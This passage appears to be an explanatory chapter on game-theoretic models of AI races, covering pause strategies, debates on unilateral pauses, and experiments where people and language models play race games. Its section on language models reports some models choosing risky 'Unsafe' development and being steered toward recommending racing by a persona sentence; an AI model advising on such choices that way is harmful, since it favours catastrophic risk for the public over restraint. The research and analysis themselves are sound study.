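A model can be dangerous without being the best, but these calculations treat an outsider as a threat only once it catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A four-month lag gives everyone else four months to prepare for each new ability of this kind before anyone can download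 it.

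## Leaders, laggards and pausing first

Most of the games so far put the developers in equal positions. In practice one is usually ahead, so two developers can face different games even when they agree about every risk. The leader may gain little by racing because it will probably win anyway, while a developer that is behind may have no other way to win.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. By a pause they mean a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible. If both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, so the model is about a delay and not a permanent ban. Four quantities decide the result:

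- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in things like computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to come second, on a scale from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is what both states lose in a disaster. It can be greater than 1, which means that disaster is worse than winning is good.
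- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh the capability gap.

The winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it raced and no chance if it paused. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability relative to that rival. The leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/σ)), where d is its effective lead. The effective lead equals the capability gap if both states make the same choice, the gap plus 0.15 if only the leader races, and the gap minus 0.15 if only the laggard races.

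In one of their cases W is 1, so the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1. If the gap is also 0.1, the leader wins 73 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, 92 percent when it races alone, and 38 percent when the laggard races alone.

### Why the laggard is more tempted

A state whose rival is pausing does better by racing if:

W × (gain in its chance of winning) > (1 + C) × (added chance of disaster)

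Disaster counts as a loss of 1 + C because the state loses a win worth 1 and suffers further harm of C. In the example, racing against a paused laggard would raise the leader's chance of winning by 19 percentage points and add 14 points of disaster risk. Racing against a paused leader would raise the laggard's chance by 35 points and add only 9 points of risk. A state that races puts a 15 percent risk on all its wins, including those it would have had without racing, which make up most of the leader's wins. The leader therefore races only if C is below 0.4, whereas the laggard races if C is below 2.8.

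If C lies between those two values, the states have different payoff orders. The table uses C = 1.5 and lists the leader's payoff first.

| Gap 0.1, C = 1.5 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.24, 0.39 |
| **Leader races** | 0.58, −0.13 | 0.40, 0.00 |

The leader is in a stag hunt, so it prefers to pause if the laggard will too. But the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by racing whatever the leader does. If the leader knows the laggard's payoffs, it expects the laggard to race, so both race. An enforcer would only have to deter the laggard. A penalty for racing of a little over 0.12 would make pausing the laggard's best choice when the leader pauses.

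### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race, either because both face a prisoner's dilemma or because one does and the other expects it to race. In Trust, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

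The table shows the values of C that produce each world, according to their formulas, when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | – | – | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Subversion cannot happen between equal rivals. With these numbers, it requires a gap of at least 0.13, because a leader with a smaller gap would probably lose if it paused alone. The following payoffs are for a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2.

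| Gap 0.2, C = 2 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Pausing is the leader's dominant strategy. If the laggard races, a leader that pauses still wins 62 percent of the time. Racing would raise that to 88 percent, but each win would carry a 15 percent risk of disaster. The laggard's dominant strategy is to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent when the leader pauses. When the leader pauses and the laggard races, the chance of disaster is 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also holds back while its rival catches up, but in that model the rival has no chance to win outright.

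The laggard does better in Subversion than if both paused, so it has no reason to sign a treaty requiring both to pause. But the leader would gain 0.37 from the treaty and the laggard would lose only 0.09, so the leader could make up the laggard's loss and still gain, for example by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. If second place were worth at least 35 percent as much as first, the laggard would pause without further compensation.

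In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, Preemption covers the widest range of C when the laggard is slightly further behind than the nearly level position where they write that it dominates. Level states both race only if C is below 1.6, but at a gap of 0.13 they both race for any C up to about 3.1. At that gap, the laggard races because it has a good chance of overtaking a paused leader, and the leader races because its lead is too small to risk pausing alone.

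### What depends on the assumed numbers

The 15 percent risk is the most questionable number. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these surveys covered the dangers of advanced AI in general. The number in the model should be how much more dangerous superintelligence is when the winner races than when it pauses, which could be much less than 15 percentage points if a pause leaves some of the danger in place.

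The same 15 percent sets how much capability a state gains by racing, so in the model more dangerous racing is also faster. This has an odd effect on two equally capable states.

| Chance of disaster if the winner raced | C above which mutual restraint is an equilibrium | C above which it is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 percent | 0.6 | 21.3 |

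A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier for the states to maintain, but it also makes each of them less willing to pause alone. The second effect arises only because the model links danger to speed. If the risk doubled to 30 percent and racing was no faster than before, both thresholds would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1. So the model is a poor guide to how a government would react if it learned that racing was more dangerous than it had thought.

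A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the value of C above which mutual restraint is an equilibrium for states that are level falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues say this is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and with *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024).

More technological uncertainty also helps, because racing improves a state's odds less when luck matters more. If σ doubles to 0.2, the Subversion example above becomes Safe Harmony. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, somebody always wins, so σ affects only who wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

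Both states in the model know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues expect that states would be more willing to pause if they didn't know this, since Armstrong and colleagues found that races are safest when no team knows anyone's capability. This holds in a simple case where the gap is 0.2 but each state thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if C is above 0.7, whereas C must be above 3.6 when both know who is ahead. A state that discovers it is behind has a new reason to race, and subjects in race experiments also took more risks when they fell behind.

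If C were 10, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium at all four gaps in the table of worlds. This result is more optimistic than the one in Papenhausen's essay, where two sides facing a 15 percent risk and a disaster 9 times as bad as winning is good are still in a stag hunt. The results differ because Papenhausen assumes that a side that holds back always loses to one that builds, while in this model a state that pauses may still win.

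In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This is only indirect evidence about C, because someone can worry more about AI and also value winning more. They accept that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk by racing.

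### Whether the leader should pause first

In Subversion, the leader is willing to pause alone. In a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, the leader would rather race if its rival races. In autumn 2026, several writers disagreed about whether it should pause first anyway.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) started the dispute with *Against SURA*, which criticises a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he defines it, SURA requires AI companies convinced that alignment is important to stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should quit, even if they work on alignment, and countries that share these concerns should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others. He objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

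Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is his fallback if nobody can arrange one. Under it, the most safety-minded of the leading companies would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and would "burn the lead" on alignment research. They would then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before the others could overtake them. Waiting that long would let them use AI systems on the brink of superintelligence to help with the research. He admits that the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause.

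Plan C requires the companies to know how close they are to dangerous AI and how far behind the next company is, both of which are hard to measure. If they pause too early, they use up their lead before they have the most useful systems to study. If they pause too late, they may already have built something they cannot control.

The effect of a first pause depends on the rival's best reply to it. Suppose one developer moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier examples.

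| Game | The rival's reply to a pause | Payoff from pausing first | Payoff from racing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stag hunt | Pause | 6 | 2 |
| Chicken | Race | 3 | 7 |

If a developer pauses first in a prisoner's dilemma, its rival exploits the pause. In chicken, the developer concedes a race it could have won by committing itself to race. In a stag hunt, a visible pause can be enough to bring about mutual restraint, because the rival no longer has to guess what the developer will do. But if the developer could easily reverse the pause in secret, the rival will still have reason to doubt it.

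Alexander's objection to SURA is therefore strongest if the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. Some supporters of stopping may not care which game the rival is in, because they believe that building such a dangerous technology is wrong whatever others do. In the terms used here, they are playing harmony, and the prospect of being exploited gives them no reason to change their minds.

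### A pause with a condition

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answered in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

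The condition greatly reduces what a developer can lose by pausing first. Suppose two developers in the earlier stag hunt are both racing, with ten periods left. If both keep racing, each gets 2 per period, or 20 in total. If one pauses for the first period while its rival races, it gets 1 for that period. If the rival then follows, the first developer gets 6 in each of the remaining nine periods. If the rival doesn't, the first developer goes back to racing and gets 2 in each. Pausing first is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is above 3 percent. If the first developer had to stay paused for all ten periods even if the rival kept racing, that chance would have to be above 22 percent.

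This assumes that the developer can resume racing without having lost ground. If the pause lowered its payoff in each later period of racing by 0.5, pausing would be worthwhile only if the rival had at least about a 14 percent chance of following. A short pause is probably less risky for a company that leads by several months than for one that leads by a few weeks.

A conditional pause may also work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional one fails. A rival that expects the leader to resume racing unless it pauses too faces the same kind of punishment as under grim trigger, so it does better to pause as long as enough periods remain. In chicken, the threat to resume is less credible, because the leader would do better to stay paused if its rival kept racing.

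Irving argues that promising to pause if others do is no easier for a company than pausing first, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals would respond, which companies don't usually do. A company that pauses alone can also define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition as others join. But it still faces some ambiguous evidence. After a month, it might have to decide whether a rival that has announced talks but is still training a model has followed.

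Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also defends stopping. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C, and he considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C on balance, although he is unsure, and thinks only extreme forms are likely to harm it. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

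### Racing now to be able to pause later

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C would require companies to widen their lead as much as possible before pausing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that this makes Plan C practically the same as openly trying to dominate. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good side build powerful AI as fast as they can so that they will be ahead when it becomes dangerous. He prefers a rule that Alexander himself once defended, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Plan C fails this test because companies that each believed they were the most responsible would all race.

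The model of Roussel and colleagues supports part of this objection. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. When C is 2, evenly matched states can keep to a mutual pause, with no risk of disaster in the model. If one of them gains a lead of 0.2, they end up in Subversion, with a 5.7 percent risk of disaster.

But level states may fail to trust each other and both race, in which case the risk is 15 percent. The lead is therefore safer if level states would race more than about 38 percent of the time. Someone who thinks an agreement between equals is unlikely has a reason to want the more careful side ahead. This calculation leaves out any danger from the race to gain the lead.

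In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too favours bargains that benefit everyone. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but denies that the better side should surrender if it tries and fails to reach an agreement. For example, he would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but doesn't think that one should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

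Pace offers comparisons in which the builder creates a new danger. In one, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly more careful than those of a competitor that is building one. The two men partly disagree about whether S is lower or higher than P. A country that disarms alone may lose its protection and make nobody safer, so S is lower than P. A second doomsday device protects nobody and adds another way for everyone to die, so S is higher than P.

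### When a state pauses first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to try something like Irving's conditional pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to to avoid losing.

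Lifland doesn't think the American lead would be enough on its own. He believes many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. This is also a problem for Plan C, because a pause that lasts only as long as the lead would end well before the research was finished. Amodei disagrees and considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

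Anthropic has nonetheless taken small steps alone. It has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research, and to delaying a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it as that research became automated. He estimates that the six-week delay would set full automation back by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Steps this small are probably weak as costly signals. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 may also be weak signals, if it would have wanted them for its own safety whatever its rivals did.

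## How people and language models play race games in experiments

Payoff tables show what a developer would gain by racing, but people may not act on them. In the race experiment mentioned earlier, where each round is a deadlock, researchers paid people to play a simplified AI race online. Each person ran a company, faced one anonymous rival and chose between Safe and Unsafe development every round.

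A Safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

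### One round and the whole race

Each round is a deadlock if only its points are counted, but the prize and the risk matter far more than the points from any round. The table gives the expected payoffs for the whole race if each player picks one action and keeps to it.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
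| 60 percent | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90 percent | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, and harmony if it were above 92 percent. So the same rounds can add up to any of four games. Two people who disagree about which game AI developers are in may be describing different stretches of the race. For example, a company deciding whether to skip a month of testing on one model might be in a deadlock if it counts only that model's sales, and in a stag hunt if it counts the risk that builds up over ten models.

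The two stag hunts require very different amounts of trust. By the formula given earlier, when the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player should play Safe throughout if the chance that its rival will do the same is above 68 percent. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, that threshold falls to 3 percent.

But players could switch actions between rounds, so a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. A rival that chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if it had chosen Safe throughout. The researchers compared four simple strategies and found that always playing Safe was never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for both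 players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last action.

### What people did

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

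The data supported neither prediction. The analysis covered 338 people, 241 of them in these two groups. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, whereas a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at the 60 percent level and 2 percent at the 90 percent level. People's choices between gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

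The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results. People in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, only just significantly more often than the other two groups. The comparison is also weak because the groups played at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

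The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient in a logistic regression was 0.86 (standard error 0.12), which means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice. That would raise a 45 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 66 percent. In the fullest version of the regression, the coefficient was 0.61. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, it was 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

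The researchers also concluded that people took more risks when they fell behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead went with a 0.30 drop in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead instead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler regression, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who choose Unsafe move ahead, so position in the race also partly reflects earlier choices. The researchers acknowledge that none of these estimates shows what caused a player's choice.

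If people match a rival's Unsafe play, they could be protecting themselves, as in a stag hunt, or punishing the rival, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment can't distinguish these motives. It also can't show which payoffs real developers face, because the researchers chose the payoffs.

This race also differs from a shared catastrophe because a setback to the winner leaves the loser's earnings untouched. With a 90 percent maximum risk, a player that plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind a rival that always plays Unsafe. It misses the prize but keeps 16.6 points on average, while two players that always play Unsafe expect only 6.8 each. A player can therefore avoid the danger by letting a reckless rival win. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the one behind would expect only about 1.7 points. The results may therefore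 not apply to the risk that AI kills everyone.

### Language models in the same race

In a follow-up, researchers had each of seven language models play the race against copies of itself. How the models play matters if companies or governments ask them for advice or let them make some decisions. The table compares the models with people over the first five rounds. The last column gives the factor that contributed most to a statistical model's predictions of each player's next choice.

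| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56 percent | Rival's last action |
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent | Rival's last action |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent | Rival's last action |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent | None stood out |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 percent | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73 to 83 percent | Rival's last action |
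| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 percent | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last action. Matching the human average therefore doesn't make a model a good stand-in for people. The predictors of players' choices are rough, especially for people and the two GPT models, whose choices were hard to predict from anything the researchers recorded. People also varied much more than any one model. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, people's races fell into all eleven groups, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

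Claude Opus 5 came closest to following the payoffs for the whole race. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. It chose Unsafe about a third of the time overall, so it apparently chose Safe at the middle level too. That would mean it raced in the deadlock and held back in both stag hunts. Its rival's last action was the best predictor of its choices only because the rival was a copy that responded to the risk the same way.

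A sentence in the prompt could affect a model's choices more than the payoffs did. The researchers gave some models a persona with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that wanted a model to recommend racing could therefore get that answer by describing itself as bold.

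It is also unclear how well some models understand the game. When tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Larger models probably do better, but an Unsafe choice may sometimes be an arithmetic mistake rather than a strategy.

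Only the two small GPT models played in races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time. Its rate was much lower with two companies, but the larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so the number of rivals may not be the reason. In the standard version of these races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With bolder personas, leading companies chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, probably because companies that often chose Unsafe had moved into the lead. These results are too limited to add much to the experiments on group size described earlier.

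### Risk scenarios written as games

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on one-off games presented as stories. They started with a database of AI risks compiled at MIT and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to match each risk to the games it could fit. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story and payoffs for each match. After it graded the results, 1,535 scenarios remained. Two people who read 30 of the stories without the payoffs agreed on the game in 26 of them.

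In one scenario, two companies are about to release AI systems that will run power grids and financial networks, and each must either finish its safety work or rush. Each company does best by rushing alone and worst by being the only one to delay, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-5.1 wrote it that way because it had been asked for a prisoner's dilemma. Risks that involved several parties fitted three games each on average, so a description of a danger is seldom enough to identify the game.

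Each model advised both sides separately. The table shows how often it recommended the cooperative action to both.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 percent | 70 percent | 97 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 percent | 31 percent | 97 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 percent | 85 percent | 95 percent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
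| Average of 15 models | 47 percent | 57 percent | 77 percent |

Across all the scenarios, including three other kinds of game, models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in an earlier version of *GT-HarmBench* with 2,009 scenarios. The stag hunt result is perhaps the most worrying for AI developers, because mutual cooperation in that game needs only trust and the models missed it in more than 40 percent of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, also reports differences between companies' models.

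The models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma almost only when it was presented as a story. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only a table of payoffs, mutual cooperation fell from about 50 percent to 3 percent in the 14 models they could still test. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98 percent to zero. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 11 percentage points. One explanation is that the stories mention harm to patients, voters or the public, which the payoffs for the two companies leave out. A model that takes that harm into account isn't facing a prisoner's dilemma. The same would be true of a developer whose leaders cared about more than its profits.

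Cooperation is also less common when different models meet. Combining the answers of different models lowers mutual cooperation by 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 7 in the stag hunt, and the most cooperative models lose the most. In these combinations, neither model knows whom it faces. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models received a score for how similar the other player was to them. In a stag hunt, a low score made them less willing to risk cooperating. Claude cooperated less at any score below 80 percent than when it had no information, though never less than half the time. In chicken, any score made the models more likely to yield.

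Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding a sentence or two to each scenario. Adding a mediator's advice worked best, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points. However, the mediator recommended the action that was best for both sides, so the models may only have been following advice. An equally respected mediator who recommended racing might have been just as persuasive.

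When models read that the other side had promised to cooperate or signed a binding contract to do so, outcomes improved on average but got worse in chicken. The disastrous outcome in chicken, in which both sides go ahead, occurred 6 percent of the time without any assurance, 26 percent after a promise and 38 percent after a contract. Each side had read that the other would yield, and in chicken the best reply to a rival that yields is to go ahead. The experiments on promises described earlier used stag hunts and a prisoner's dilemma, so they could not have revealed this danger. If AI developers are playing chicken, a pledge of restraint from each could make both more likely to race.

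## What two-by-two games leave out

The last few sections covered models with repeated choices, more than two developers, or developers of unequal strength. In most of those models, each developer still had one set of preferences and knew the payoffs, and racing always brought more danger and a better chance of winning. Dropping any one of these simplifications may overturn some of the conclusions.

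### Developers with divided preferences

A payoff table gives each developer one ranking of the outcomes, but founders, investors, staff and governments may rank them differently. Suppose a company's leaders count all the harm a disaster would do, while its investors count only the money they would lose. Both groups value mutual restraint at 6 and speed at 2. The leaders put the danger at 3 if one developer races and 4 if both do, while the investors put it at 1 and 1.5.

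| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Investors | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If the rival holds back, the leaders want to hold back too, but the investors want to race. The company's choice depends on how heavily the investors can penalize the leaders for restraint, for example by selling their shares or refusing new funding. Mutual restraint is self-enforcing only if the penalty is below 1, the difference between R and T in this example. A penalty of 0.5 would leave the leaders in a stag hunt but raise their trust threshold from 50 to 75 percent. So a chief executive can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still run a company that races against a restrained rival.

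Anthropic has tried to protect its leaders from this kind of pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, but they can pay less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might do this because of the company's public-benefit status.

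Governments can also penalize restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how customers use AI, not how fast companies develop it, but a government could put similar pressure on a company that slowed down.

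Some investors may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Sunil (2026) reported in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell 13 percent, according to *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Investors in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a joint slowdown, because they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If they sold because they expected a joint slowdown, they were closer to deadlock, a game in which players prefer mutual racing. But they may have been reacting to the warning about AI's dangers or to the prospect of regulation.

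An investor with equal stakes in two rival companies has no reason to want either to race, because it gains nothing when one overtakes the other. With the investors' payoffs in the table, its average return is 6 if both companies hold back, 5 if one races and 4.5 if both do.

Staff may favour restraint too. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit so that they can analyse a worst case, but they don't find the assumption plausible. They point out that employees at technology companies have shown they care about the effects of what they build. They also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling.

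### Companies inside rival states

Companies compete inside states that also compete with each other, so restraint among companies in one country can look like losing to foreign rivals. Suppose two companies in one country have a foreign rival. As before, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each home company, and speed is worth 2 to either one against the other. The first racer in either country creates a danger of 3, and each additional racer adds 1.

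| What the foreign rival does | T | R | P | S | Game between the home companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Races | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Races, and costs each home company 2.5 if neither keeps up | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Deadlock |

In the second row, the foreign rival has already created most of the danger. A home company that races adds only 1 to that danger and gains 2 from speed, so racing becomes the dominant strategy even though there is no penalty for losing to the foreign rival. In the third row, the penalty for falling behind the foreign rival is so large that both home companies would rather both race than both hold back.

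A pact between two companies may therefore need only reassurance while a foreign rival holds back, but may need an enforcer once that rival races. Even if the rival never slowed down, a law that held both home companies back would still raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3 in the second row.

Companies that oppose such a law have a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, because doing so makes the third row seem more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for lighter regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and presenting themselves as essential to national security. Abraham and colleagues leave this out of their model by assuming that countries set priorities and their companies follow them.

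A state isn't a single player either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American ruling party is also playing a game to keep power, with a presidential election every four years. A party that cares mostly about what happens before the next election is like an impatient player in a repeated game, so the threat of a race several years later may not deter it.

### Kinds and degrees of restraint

A developer can slow its training, delay a release, withhold a system or spend more on safety. These options differ in how much they slow the developer down and how easily a rival can see them. The following ratings are rough.

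| Form of restraint | Can a rival see it? | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing training | Not without inspections | High |
| Delaying a release | Yes, if the developer announces it | Low, if the developer keeps using the model itself |
| Withholding a system | Yes, if the developer announces it | Low, since the main cost is lost sales |
| Spending more on safety | The budget, but not what it achieves | Depends on whether it takes staff and computers from other research |

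The forms of restraint that are easiest to see, such as delaying a release, often do little to slow development. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, so an unreleased model could still help it build the next one. Anthropic also warns in its filing, Nolan reports, that misaligned models could cause harm while the company is using them internally. Fudenberg and Koh leave this danger out of their model of hidden progress. If internal use is dangerous, two developers could both delay their releases and hardly reduce the danger.

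An analyst quoted by 凤凰网 proposed a stricter test. He would believe Anthropic was really slowing down if it postponed its share sale or announced a six-month pause in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

Limiting developers to two actions can also make restraint look more stable than it is. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed, but a simpler example shows the problem. In the leaders' stag hunt above, a developer that races alone ends up 1 worse off, because it gains 2 from speed but loses 3 from the added danger. Suppose instead that it can speed up by any fraction, and that its gain rises in proportion to the extra speed while the loss from danger rises with its square. If it goes a third of the way towards racing, it gains 0.67 and loses only 0.33, so it gets 6.33 rather than the 6 it gets from restraint.

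Its rival has the same temptation. If the slower developer's contribution to the danger also rises with the square of its extra speed, up to 1, and both go a third of the way, each gets about 5.6. They are then in a small prisoner's dilemma, although neither would have started an all-out race. This happens because a little extra speed adds almost no danger. If it were very dangerous, the developers would stay at the safe pace.

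Roussel and colleagues expect a middle option, such as continuing development with more attention to safety, to be rational only under very specific circumstances. In this example, a middle speed is the best reply to restraint whenever the gain from racing is less than twice the danger a lone racer creates. This condition holds in every stag hunt and some prisoner's dilemmas.

Agreements are also harder to enforce when restraint is a matter of degree. Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, and that a company may break one unintentionally if it doesn't foresee the effects of spending too little on safety.

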